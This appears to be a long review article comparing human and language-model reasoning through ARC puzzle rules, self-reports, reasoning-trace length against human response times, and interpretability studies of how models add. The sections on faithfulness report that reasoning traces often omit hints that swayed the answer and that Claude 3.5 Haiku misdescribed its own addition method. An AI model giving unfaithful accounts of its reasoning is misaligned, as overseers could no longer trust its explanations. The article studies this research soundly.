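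A small follow-up gives some evidence that models rely on the digits. Beger and colleagues replaced each digit with a symbol, such as a question mark for 1, in the public versions of two related tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, and left the puzzles otherwise unchanged. The accuracy of GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, fell from about 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from about 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. They conclude that the model had overfitted to the usual format, although unfamiliar symbols might be harder to process, and people might find them harder too.

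The human data are also incomplete. If the unclassified human rules were all unintended or wrong, they would nearly close the gap, but leaving them out raises the human share of such rules only from 7% to 9%. The missing rules for wrong answers are a bigger obstacle to a full comparison. o3 stated the intended rule on about 57% of all the puzzles it received as numbers. People did so on at least 54%, but the figure could be as high as 95% if every unclassified or uncollected rule was an intended one. The data are therefore useful for comparing how people and o3 reach correct answers, but are much weaker evidence of how often each finds the intended idea.

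Another difficulty is that "intended" means intended by the designers, who are not the reference humans. Here the reference humans mostly found the rules the designers intended, since 91% of the human rules that the researchers could classify were intended. Classifying rules also takes judgment. When four annotators independently sorted 192 rules, pairs of them agreed 84.8% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.70.

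The models' rules also changed from run to run. Beger and colleagues gave each model 48 of the test grids three times, presented as numbers, without access to tools. The overall share of rules in each category stayed stable, but a model's rule fell in the same category all three times on only 54% to 56% of the grids. Two runs of o3 agreed 68% of the time, compared with about 47% if o3 had picked categories at random in its overall proportions. So some puzzles reliably lead o3 to one kind of rule, but a single rule is weak evidence of how it solves a given puzzle. Some of the variation may come from the annotators rather than the model. Nobody gave the people the same puzzles twice, so their consistency is unknown.

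### What people do while they solve such puzzles

A stated rule summarizes how someone solved a puzzle, but the steps they took can also be recorded. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) collected such records for CogARC, their set of 75 puzzles from the original ARC. Forty people took part under supervision and 220 online. They drew their answers in a grid editor that logged every change, and had up to three attempts at each puzzle. On average, the supervised group solved about 90% of the puzzles and the online group about 80%.

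Ahn and colleagues measured how alike two people's solutions were by listing each person's edits (which cell they changed and to what colour), then dividing the number of edits the two people shared by the number of different edits either of them made. If one person makes edits *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and the other makes *c*, *d* and *e*, they share two out of five, so the similarity is 0.4. In the online group, harder puzzles tended to have lower average similarity (r = −0.83).

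This suggests that people take more varied routes when the rule is hard to find, but edit overlap is an imperfect measure of strategy. On an easy puzzle, nearly everyone draws the same final grid, so their edits overlap even if they reasoned differently. On a hard one, they submit different grids, so their edits must differ. The measure also ignores order, so two people who fill in the same cells from opposite ends count as identical.

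Much of the reasoning also happened before anyone drew anything. People waited longer before their first edit on harder puzzles (r = 0.69). How directly they then drew their answer had no relation to difficulty. An edit log therefore says more about how people carry out a rule than about how they find it. (The waiting time is a measure of effort in its own right, as is the length of a model's reasoning trace.)

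The wrong answers are more revealing. Ahn and colleagues counted an error as common when at least five people submitted the same incorrect grid on their first attempt. On a puzzle that asked people to complete a rotating pattern, 54 people got the answer right and 71 submitted one of three common errors. The grids allow so many possible answers that this many people could hardly have submitted the same ones by chance. They had probably found a plausible but unintended rule.

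The ConceptARC comparison lacks these cases because it has no human rules for wrong answers. People also misread the examples in systematic ways, so a wrong rule does not make a model unlike them. Checking whether models submit the same wrong grids as people would tell us more. CogARC tested only people, but its data would allow that comparison.

### How well people know their own reasons

Both comparisons of rules assume that a report is related to the process it describes. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people may have "little or no direct introspective access" to their higher mental processes. People were sometimes unaware of what had influenced them, of their own response, or of the causal link between the two. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people who are asked for reasons often apply a general theory about what would cause such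 behaviour. That would explain why, in a variety of studies, participants were no better than outside observers at naming what had affected them.

In a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, people had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to hold at once. The solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier brushed against a cord and set it moving. Many then found the solution, but those who said it came to them in a single step did not mention the hint.

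Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that the accuracy of a report depends on what the researcher asks for and when. In their model, people can report whatever they are attending to, because it is in short-term memory. They go wrong when asked about something they never attended to, because they then have to infer an answer. For instance, a participant cannot remember why she behaved differently from people in another group, because she never compared herself with them. In many of the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed, researchers asked questions of this kind or asked too late. Ericsson and Simon also point out that everyone in Maier's experiment who described more than one step reported the hint.

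When people report on a specific choice as they make it, their reports fit their behaviour closely. In one card-sorting experiment, people gave reasons inconsistent with their card placement on 2 of 1,962 trials. In another, their card placement broke their stated rule on 11 of 34,408 trials.

The second figure comes from a re-examination of a study that had seemed to show a gap between the rules people state and what they do. In the original study, people placed cards correctly on 71.8% of trials but stated a correct rule on only 48%. With only two piles, guessing would be right half the time. If someone knows the answer on a share *k* of the trials and guesses on the others, the expected accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/2. An accuracy of 71.8% then gives *k* = 43.6%, close to the 48% of trials with a correct rule.

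Ericsson and Simon accept that reports leave things out, but they do not think this discredits what the reports do contain. People do not mention steps that practice has made automatic, and they tend to fall silent when a problem is very demanding. In later experiments, however, reports given after the event contained substantial forgetting or fabrication.

The ConceptARC participants presumably wrote their rules just after solving each puzzle, since the experimenters kept rules only for correct answers. They were describing a specific puzzle while they still remembered it well, which is close to the conditions Ericsson and Simon recommend. But each rule was still a retrospective summary, and a person who had tried other ideas first had no reason to mention them.

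### How well models' reports fit their answers

Beger and colleagues checked whether each rule a model reported described the grid it produced. When the puzzles were presented as numbers, the rule matched the grid in 98.1% of cases for o3, 94.5% for Gemini and 92.4% for Claude, excluding rules too unclear to judge and grids in an invalid format. These results are reassuring and resemble the evidence from the card-sorting experiments.

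Checking a model's stated rule against its grid is still a weak test of how the model found its answer, because different rules can produce the same grid. For the row 1, 5, 8, the middle-colour rule and Claude's sorting rule both give 5. The models also had to write the rule before the grid, so a model could have fitted the grid to the rule. It could also have settled on the grid in its reasoning trace and then written a rule to suit it.

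A stronger test changes something that affects the answer and then checks whether the model mentions it. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), in effect a version of Maier's experiment for reasoning models. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. When the hint changed a model's answer to the one it suggested, they checked whether the reasoning trace mentioned using it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time, so the traces usually left out something that had influenced the answer.

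Planted hints are an artificial case, and tests without them give lower rates of unfaithful reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of reversed questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Some models systematically answered yes to both, or no to both, and wrote a plausible argument each time, so something other than the stated argument must have settled at least one answer. This happened on about 13% of pairs for GPT-4o mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode. Claude's low rate here is compatible with its higher rate in the planted-hint tests, because paired questions reveal unfaithful reasoning only when the hidden influence makes the two answers contradict each other.

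These figures are for models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may have different rates. They also have no direct human equivalent, because Maier's participants solved one practical problem and the models answered large sets of questions. But the failures look similar, since in both cases the solver gives a sensible account that leaves out something that affected the answer.

Unlike a person thinking aloud, whose thoughts go on whether or not she voices them, a model reads back everything it has written when it produces the next word. The trace is therefore part of the process and can carry intermediate results that the model uses later. On a long calculation, a model would find it hard to reach the right answer without writing down at least some of the important steps. On an easy question, it may need no written steps, and then its explanation can differ from the computation it performed.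 For example, one of Anthropic's models explained a short addition by the carrying method taught in school, but researchers who traced its internal activity found that it had computed the sum another way.

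## Comparing effort through response times and reasoning length

Even if a reasoning trace leaves out what decided the answer, researchers can measure its length. Psychologists use response times in much the same way. Siegler could check children's reports of how they added because counting up from the larger number takes a predictable amount of time. If a model also produces longer traces on the problems that take people longer, that is evidence of process match that doesn't depend on self-reports.

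Researchers usually measure the length of a reasoning trace in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model produces one at a time. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, processing time would be a poor measure because it depends more on the computer than on the model's effort. The same 500-token trace takes half as long to produce on a machine that runs twice as fast.

Human response time, too, reflects more than effort. It includes reading the question and pressing a key, and people partly choose how long to think. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 12 million games and found that players thought longer in positions where further thought was more useful, and that stronger players did this more.

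### The cost-of-thinking study

In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), Andrea de Varda and four colleagues gave people and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 the same problems from seven tasks: arithmetic in numerals, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, a second type of logic problem, relational reasoning (if Ann is taller than Bo and Bo is taller than Cy, who is tallest?), intuitive judgments about everyday situations, and ARC's coloured-grid puzzles.

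A within-task correlation compares problems of one kind. It is high if, for example, the syllogisms that take people longest also get the longest reasoning traces from the model. An across-task correlation compares task averages, with one point per task. In a social media thread, de Varda (2025) reported within-task correlations averaging 0.57 and an across-task correlation of 0.97. Pooling the problems from all tasks gave a correlation of 0.92. Arithmetic took the least effort for both people and the model, and ARC took the most.

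The two kinds of correlation can differ completely. In this invented example, each task has three problems, listed from fastest to slowest for people.

| Task | People's times (seconds) | Model's tokens | Average time | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 2, 3, 4 | 120, 110, 100 | 3 | 110 |
| Syllogisms | 10, 15, 20 | 600, 550, 500 | 15 | 550 |
| Grid puzzles | 20, 30, 40 | 1,200, 1,100, 1,000 | 30 | 1,100 |

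The across-task correlation is 1, because in each task the model averages about 37 tokens for every second people take. But within every task the correlation is −1, because the model writes least about the problems people find hardest. Pooling all nine problems gives 0.84, so a high correlation over many individual problems can come almost entirely from differences between tasks.

The within-task correlation of 0.57 is therefore the more informative result. It means that trace length accounts for about a third of the variation in people's times. The correlation also varied between tasks. It was 0.43 for syllogisms and 0.27 for relational reasoning, where trace length accounts for only about 7% of the variation.

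### Seven averages and the length of the question

The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.80 to 0.99 for a correlation of 0.97 over seven points, so chance is a smaller problem than the many ways in which the seven tasks differ at once. A grid puzzle contains more material than a sum, takes more steps, and is less familiar. Any quantity that is small for sums and large for grid puzzles will correlate well with people's times, even if it is unrelated to thinking. For example, the number of characters in each question might correlate well with them.

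Question length can also produce a correlation between response time and reasoning length within a task. People need more time to read a longer question, and a model may well write a longer trace because there is more to restate and discuss. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, found that response time correlated with question length at 0.669, even though every question had the same format.

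A partial correlation estimates how closely two quantities match after removing what a third one can predict:

> partial *r* = (*r*<sub>TK</sub> − *r*<sub>TL</sub> × *r*<sub>KL</sub>) / √((1 − *r*<sub>TL</sub>²)(1 − *r*<sub>KL</sub>²)),

where T is people's time, K is the model's token count and L is the length of the question. Suppose time correlates with length at 0.67 and tokens correlate with length at 0.60. If length were the only link between them, time and tokens would still correlate at 0.67 × 0.60, or about 0.40. If they actually correlate at 0.57, the partial correlation is 0.28.

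This correction can go too far. The sum 14 + 23 + 35 is longer than 14 + 23, but it also takes an extra step, so removing the effect of length removes some real difficulty too. A cleaner comparison uses questions of equal length but different difficulty, such as 27 + 12 and 27 + 15, where only the second requires carrying a one.

### The letters of 2026

The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which published the study, printed three critical letters in 2026, and de Varda and colleagues replied to each. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) summarizes the exchange.

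Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, objected that nobody had changed the length of the traces to see what happened. They varied the effort setting of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, which is supposed to control how much it writes before answering, and in one condition removed the trace altogether. On five of the six tasks, accuracy hardly changed. Models will write long traces even about 2 + 2, and when the researchers gave GPT-OSS-120B 12 sums, it wrote about as much for two-digit numbers as for one-digit numbers, although people took longer over the two-digit ones.

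Vankov and colleagues suggest that models learn to write at length about hard problems because their training data pairs hard problems with long demonstrations. On this view, a model writes longer traces for harder problems as a matter of style, without doing any extra work.

In reply, de Varda and colleagues argued that traces are linked to accuracy and that they get longer with the main things that make arithmetic hard, such as having more numbers to add or needing to carry. The trace for 2 + 2 is close to the shortest the model writes for anything, though it may look long.

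The experiment without traces raises an objection that is difficult to answer. If a model is just as accurate without writing a trace, it did not need the tokens it normally writes, and "cost of thinking" is a misleading name for them. The effort settings are weaker evidence, since extra thinking can raise accuracy only on problems that a solver would otherwise get wrong. Arthur found that higher effort did make models more accurate on the hardest third of a different set of problems.

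Yueqing Hu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argued in the second letter that a trace may be scaffolding, text that influences what the model writes next without faithfully representing the computation. The reply was that a trace doesn't have to be faithful for its length to predict how long people think. Tests with planted hints suggest that traces are incomplete, but so are people's explanations of their own reasoning, and psychologists still find response times useful. De Varda told MIT News that traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, and that the real computation probably isn't in words.

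This reply works for the content of a trace but less well for its length. A person's response time includes whatever processing led to the answer, even if she misdescribes that processing. But training shapes a model's trace, and could make it longer or shorter without changing how much work the answer needs.

Marin Dujmović argued that two systems can behave similarly without sharing a mechanism, just as a bird and a car both take longer to travel farther though only the car has an engine. De Varda and colleagues accepted that they had not shown a common algorithm, but said that the match still needed explaining. They placed their finding at what they call the rational level, which concerns what a problem demands of any solver that uses limited resources sensibly.

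The two sorting programs make this position easier to assess. On randomly ordered lists of 2, 4, 8 and 16 items, Quicksort makes on average about 1, 5, 17 and 51 comparisons, and Mergesort about 1, 5, 16 and 46. These counts correlate at more than 0.99 because longer lists are more work for any reasonable method. Among lists of the same length, one that is already in order takes Quicksort more comparisons than average and Mergesort fewer. A correlation in effort across easy and hard problems can therefore come entirely from the demands of the task. Evidence about the procedure has to come from problems that are equally demanding in general but harder for one method than for another.

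### Changing the effort setting

To test the objection from Vankov and colleagues, Hu and Wang then ran GPT-OSS-120B and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B at low, medium and high effort on six of the original tasks, leaving out ARC. The effort setting made almost no difference to the match with people. The across-task correlation was 0.89 at all three settings. Within tasks, the correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.91, depending on the task and the model, but barely changed with the effort setting.

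Hu and Wang conclude that the match is a stable result of training, arguing that a coincidence would not survive a change in the effort setting. But on arithmetic, the models wrote about the same number of tokens at every setting, so the correlation could hardly have moved. Hu and Wang report this themselves and infer that the setting caps the trace's length but doesn't determine how the model divides its effort between problems. Their statistical tests were also inconclusive. The data were about 2.4 times as likely if the effort setting made no difference to the match as if it made some, which falls short of even moderate evidence. The experiment does weaken the case that Vankov and colleagues built on the low, medium and high settings, because a setting that barely changes the trace cannot show that the length of the trace doesn't matter. It doesn't affect their evidence from the condition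 with no trace.

The arithmetic results are more useful. Hu and Wang compared easier and harder problems in four ways: addition versus subtraction, sums without carrying versus sums with carrying, two numbers versus three, and one-digit versus two-digit numbers. The models wrote more on the harder problems in 47 of 48 comparisons, but these are really 16 comparisons, each repeated at three settings that barely differed. In several of the comparisons, the harder problems are also longer to read.

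Carrying is the best test of the four because it can make a sum harder without making it longer. People took significantly longer on sums that required carrying when the sums were in numerals (p = 0.007) but not when they were in words (p = 0.26). GPT-OSS-120B showed the same pattern in the length of its reasoning, but the smaller model did not.

Hu and Wang argue that a habit of writing more about hard-looking problems would not follow human difficulty this closely. The result does count against a crude version of that habit, in which the model reacts only to how long or complicated a question looks. But it isn't strong evidence that humans and models share a method. An effect that is significant in one format and not in another may not differ reliably between the two, and carrying a one adds a step for any human or machine that adds column by column. Hu and Wang also say the match improves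 as models get larger, but they compared only two models.

### Models trained to copy traces

If models learn trace length from long demonstrations, the trace lengths of a model trained only on such demonstrations should match people's response times well. Hu and other colleagues tested models trained in roughly this way, by distillation. Developers train a student model to reproduce the traces of a strong reasoning model, the teacher, and the student learns to write long, plausible working. According to Hu and Wang's summary, the average within-task correlation between trace length and people's times was 0.64 for the teachers and 0.34 for the students. Trace length could therefore account for about 41% of the variation in people's times for the teachers and about 12% for the students.

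This is a problem for the explanation that Vankov and colleagues offered, because the students were trained on many long traces and still matched people less well. Hu and Wang take it to mean that the match comes from reinforcement learning itself. That is possible, but students are typically smaller than their teachers, and a weaker model may struggle with different problems. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of one model, one by copying traces and one by reinforcement learning. The students' traces also kept the form of extended reasoning after losing much of the resemblance in effort, so process match should not be judged by how a trace reads.

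### Explaining what happened in a story

Arthur tested the match on a different kind of reasoning and controlled for the length of the question. In abductive reasoning, people look for the best explanation for an observation, such as rain as the reason for wet grass. Each of the 160 items gave the beginning and end of a short story and two guesses about what happened in between. In one, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and at the end the performers have to pretend that something was part of the act. The guesses are that Alec jumped up in front of everyone and that his phone rang during a performance, and the second is correct.

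Arthur chose this task because a model can learn which forms of syllogism are more difficult and could write more about those without searching any harder. These stories have no logical form that reveals how hard they are. The reason is sound, but a model may have learned other signs that a story is ambiguous, and Arthur acknowledges that the items may have appeared in the models' training data.

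The 120 participants each answered 40 items, as quickly as they could while staying accurate. Arthur compared their average times with the traces of seven reasoning models, most of which de Varda and colleagues had also used. With question length removed, the partial correlations were:

| Model | Partial correlation with people's times |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.55 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.36 |
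| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.30 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (not a reasoning model) | 0.20 |

All eight are reliably above zero, so question length cannot fully explain them. People's response times had a reliability of 0.86, so the noise ceiling for a correlation is 0.93. By Arthur's calculation, the best model accounts for 35% of the variation that a perfect model could explain.

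DeepSeek-V3 had no training as a reasoning model, and Arthur asked it to think step by step. Its match to human effort was the weakest, but the difference between it and DeepSeek-R1 could easily be chance (p = 0.22). If reinforcement learning creates the resemblance in effort, as the copying study suggests, these two models should differ more clearly. With 160 items, the test may have been too small to detect a moderate difference, so the question remains open.

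Arthur also found that a single run understates the match. In the runs behind the table, the models always chose the most probable next token. Arthur then let three of them choose with some randomness, as their developers recommend, and averaged the token counts over 10 or 25 runs. GPT-OSS-20B's partial correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55, Qwen3-32B's rose from 0.23 to 0.32, and DeepSeek-R1's rose only slightly. Averaging reduces the influence of unusually long or short traces, much as averaging ratings from more people reduces the influence of unusual ratings. Too much randomness weakened the match, and at a very high setting GPT-OSS-20B's correlation fell to 0.22.

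### Right and wrong answers to the same problem

These correlations all compare one problem with another. Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, instead compared successful and failed attempts at the same problem. In data from people and five reasoning models on the same set of problems, both people and models took longer on harder problems, as the earlier studies would predict. But models wrote more when they got a problem wrong than when they got the same problem right, while people spent less time on their failed attempts.

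A correlation between people's response times and a model's reasoning length can miss a difference in how much effort each spends on wrong answers. Suppose people take 30 seconds when they get an easy problem right and 20 when they get it wrong, while a model writes 900 tokens when it is right and 1,400 when it is wrong. On a hard problem, all four figures double. People's times and the model's tokens then rise together with difficulty, whether the answers are right or wrong. But people spend less time on wrong answers than on right ones, while the model writes more.

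People who answer wrongly may have given up or settled for the first plausible idea. If a model's training rewarded only the final answer, it penalized long failures no more than short ones, so the model had less incentive to learn to stop early. The models' extra tokens might also result from the failure, if a model that can't find a solution keeps checking and restarting. Either way, this is a difference in process between solvers with similar effort profiles. Arthur's correlations, which did not change significantly when the analysis included only correct answers, could not have revealed it.

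It is also unclear whether token counts behave like amounts of work. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes a test of ten reasoning models in which most wrote more as a task got harder. The researchers then joined pairs of mathematics problems into single questions. If tokens measured work, a pair should take about as many tokens as its two problems take separately, added together, but this was not true of any model. The result would count against a resemblance to people only if people's response times did add up, which would have to be tested in a separate experiment.

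Effort is still good evidence against some procedures. A machine that looked up stored answers, like the one Block imagined, should take no longer over 27 + 15 than over 27 + 12, unless someone had programmed the delay. If a model's reasoning traces are longer for sums that require carrying, the model is responding to something that makes those sums harder for people. But a schoolchild adding in columns and a program using some other method might both slow down on those sums. To tell them apart, researchers need to test sums on which the two methods would produce different delays, or examine what the model computes between tokens.

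## Comparing internal mechanisms

Researchers who have a language model's files can record every number the model computes between one token and the next, but the numbers aren't labeled with what they represent. The model passes the text through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Attention heads copy information from one token to another, and artificial neurons transform the information at a single token.

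Researchers can interpret activations by training a probe, a simple program that predicts something from them, such as whether a sum needs a carry. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information. The model may not use it, though, so researchers also change the activations and see whether the model's answer changes as predicted.

### Tracing features and changing them

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did both with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Single neurons are hard to interpret because each usually responds to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a replacement model that imitates Haiku's neurons with 30 million "features", many of which respond to something recognisable, such as mentions of Texas. For a given prompt, they then drew a graph of which features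 strengthened or weakened which others. *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, describes the method.

When Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". Because the replacement model only approximates Haiku, the graph is a hypothesis, which Lindsey and colleagues tested by altering Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and made Haiku name other state capitals. Replacing the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland made Haiku answer "Sacramento". The intermediate step therefore affects the answer, although they also found a shortcut that operates alongside it.

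The researchers gained satisfying insight from the method on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and they estimate that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The method taught in school for 36 + 59 is to add 6 and 9, write down the 5, carry the 1, and add the tens. Haiku's graph for this problem instead has two paths that run at the same time.

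One path works with approximate sizes. Features for adding something near 57 feed a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. The other path uses only the last digits. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The two paths then combine to give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

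This method needs no carry as long as the estimate is close enough. With an estimate of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 is 95. With an estimate of 89 it would be 85, which is also what a pupil gets by forgetting to carry the 1. (Haiku weighs many features and doesn't simply pick the nearest candidate, so this is a simplification.)

Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for 6 + 9 is also active outside written sums, in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. For example, volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When they replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, Haiku gave the year as 1998 instead of 1995, as the two-path account predicts.

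Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. They traced the sum again in this longer conversation and found the same two paths, so the explanation was wrong. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do sums in a separate process that gave it no access to its own method.

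*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which models reported accurately on their internal states, though inconsistently. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examines whether training could make such reports faithful.

People also give false accounts of their own decisions. Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph before asking why they had chosen it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that the explanations for swapped and genuine choices differed little. Haiku's false account of how it adds is therefore weaker evidence that it is unlike people than the method it actually uses.

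### Adding by rotating around a circle

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three mid-sized models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, represent the numbers they add. They tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the activations for a number combine a straight line, which tracks its size, with positions on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. They call this shape a helix because a line combined with circles makes a spiral.

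One proposal is that language models add by rotation, which *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains with a clock, where one hour past 12 is 1. On a circle with ten marks, each step is a turn of 36 degrees. In 36 + 59, the last digits 6 and 9 are at 216 and 324 degrees. These add up to 540 degrees, a full turn plus 180 degrees, which is the mark for 5, the last digit of 95.

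On the circle with 100 marks, each step is 3.6 degrees, so 36 and 59 add up to 342 degrees, the mark for 95. The marks are so close together that a little noise would turn 95 into 94 or 96. The ten-mark circle tolerates far more noise but gives only the last digit. A model can therefore combine a rough reading from a large circle with exact readings from small ones, which closely resembles Haiku's two paths.

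A neural network has no dial to turn, but it could get the same result by multiplying and subtracting:

> cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*.

For angles of 216 and 324 degrees, this gives (−0.81 × 0.81) − (−0.59 × −0.59), which rounds to −1.00. On the ten-mark circle, only the mark for 5 has a cosine of −1.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by changing the first number in a sum, then inserting activations for the original number reconstructed from the helix alone. In GPT-J, this restored the original answer about 86% as strongly as inserting the real activations did, compared with 37% for a smooth curve with as many parameters. However, they could not find the step in which the model performs the rotation, and they say rotation may be only one of several methods the models use.

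Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) had earlier found a similar division of labour in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They trained GPT-2-XL further on addition until it got 99.7% of new sums right. For 15 + 93, some parts of the model favoured all numbers close to 108, and others favoured all even numbers or all numbers ending in 8. The same kind of model trained on addition without first learning from ordinary text did not develop the second group of parts and was less accurate.

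### Confirmations and limits

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) describes the arithmetic of four models, including GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, as a "bag of heuristics". About 200 neurons per layer were enough to produce correct answers, and most of them each followed a simple rule. For 226 − 68, one neuron raises the probability of every answer between 150 and 180. Other neurons follow different rules, and together their small contributions favour 158.

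This conflicts with the rotation account less than it seems to. A neuron that responds whenever a sum ends in 5 follows a simple rule, but it could equally be detecting one of the ten marks on the circle. Some of the disagreement is about whether a set of such neurons counts as an algorithm.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that when Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?", groups of neurons each work out the sum on one circle, which supports the idea that the circles matter. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. It does not move six places round the separate circle on which it represents the months. The same 28 neurons add months, weekdays, hours and ordinary numbers.

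The researchers confirmed this by copying activations from one prompt to another. When they copied from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model usually answered "February". Copying in the other direction made it answer 14, or sometimes 114. Even when the model got a question about months wrong, such as twenty months after October, it had usually computed the right total (here 30) and then failed to convert it into a month.

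These findings also show that a circle in a model's activations may play no part in the calculation. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion by looking for regular cycles of 2, 5 and 10 in how various systems represent numbers. The cycles appeared in every system examined, and even in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text. The researchers then tested whether a probe could predict a number's last digit from its representation. Kappa, which is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect prediction, was 0.85 for a transformer, the design that nearly all current language models use. It was at chance level for an older type of network trained on the same text, although that network's cycles were stronger. On average, the older network represented numbers differently according to their last digit, but numbers with the same last digit varied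 so much that the groups overlapped.

Detecting information inside a model can also be easier than using it to control the model. Dalton's *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes probes that could detect carries in Olmo-3-7B, an open model. Dalton then tried to switch the carry on or off in 64 pairs of sums where this should change only one digit of the answer. The more successful of the two main methods produced the predicted answer 8 times out of 64 in the fully trained model and once in an earlier version. The model may spread the carry across many activations, it may not use the carry in the expected way, or the methods may have missed it.

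### Is this a non-human way to add?

Adults remember the answers to most one-digit sums. For the rest, they may count up, as the children in Siegler's study did, or break the sum into easier parts, for example by turning 9 + 6 into 10 + 5. Both children and adults take longer and make more mistakes as the numbers get larger. Psychologists have attributed this problem-size effect to two causes: people practice large sums less, which makes the answers harder to recall, and they use slower methods for them more often.

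Haiku's feature for 6 + 9 works much like a remembered fact, as Lindsey and colleagues point out. People also seem to do something somewhat similar to its parallel checks on size and last digit. When psychologists ask people whether a finished sum is right, they reject 2 + 2 = 9 faster than 2 + 2 = 5. They also tend to reject a wrong answer faster if it is odd when the right one is even. So people seem to have some sense of an answer's size and whether it is odd or even without working it out in full. A student could also use Haiku's method deliberately on a multiple-choice test by picking the option that is about the right size and ends in 5.

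The circles are also less strange than they sound, because the last digit of a number written in base 10 repeats every ten steps. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that decimal digits fit their description of a helix. The cycles that Fu and colleagues found in raw text come from the way people write and use numbers.

Timing is a clearer difference. People take longer to add larger numbers, which psychologists call the problem-size effect. A model that answers in one token passes through the same layers for 2 + 3 as for 8 + 9, so it can show this effect only in its mistakes, not in the amount of computing it does. Psychologists also don't usually describe people adding two-digit numbers by combining a rough total with an exact last digit, without a carry. However, people often leave automatic steps out of their reports, and nobody has traced a person's addition in comparable detail, so a similar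 process could go unnoticed. Haiku's method is clearly different from the one taught in school, but the evidence doesn't establish that it is non-human.

These findings also don't apply to every model or every sum. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) summarises studies of other models that found separate neurons for each decimal place and components that add columns and pass on carries. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, describes an account of long addition in which a noisy internal carry signal causes a digit to be off by one.

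Writing out the steps may change the method again. In Dalton's experiments, Olmo-3's written statements about carries had more influence on the text that followed them after the later stages of post-training than they had before. A model that writes out the columns may therefore follow the school method in writing but use a quite different method for each small sum.

### Comparing activations with brain recordings

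Nobody can trace a human brain the way Lindsey and colleagues traced Haiku, so researchers compare recordings of brain activity with a model's activations. A recording may consist of voltages at 64 places on the scalp, while a model may have thousands of activations at each layer, and there is no obvious way to pair them up.

Representational similarity analysis avoids the problem by comparing distances. Researchers show the same items to people and to a model, measure how much the brain's responses to the two items in each pair differ, and do the same for the model's activations. Then they correlate the two lists of distances. Here is an invented example with four words.

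| Pair | Distance in the brain | Distance in model A | Distance in model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog, cat | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| dog, car | 5 | 0.7 | 1 |
| dog, bus | 6 | 0.9 | 1 |
| cat, car | 5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| cat, bus | 5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| car, bus | 2 | 0.3 | 0 |

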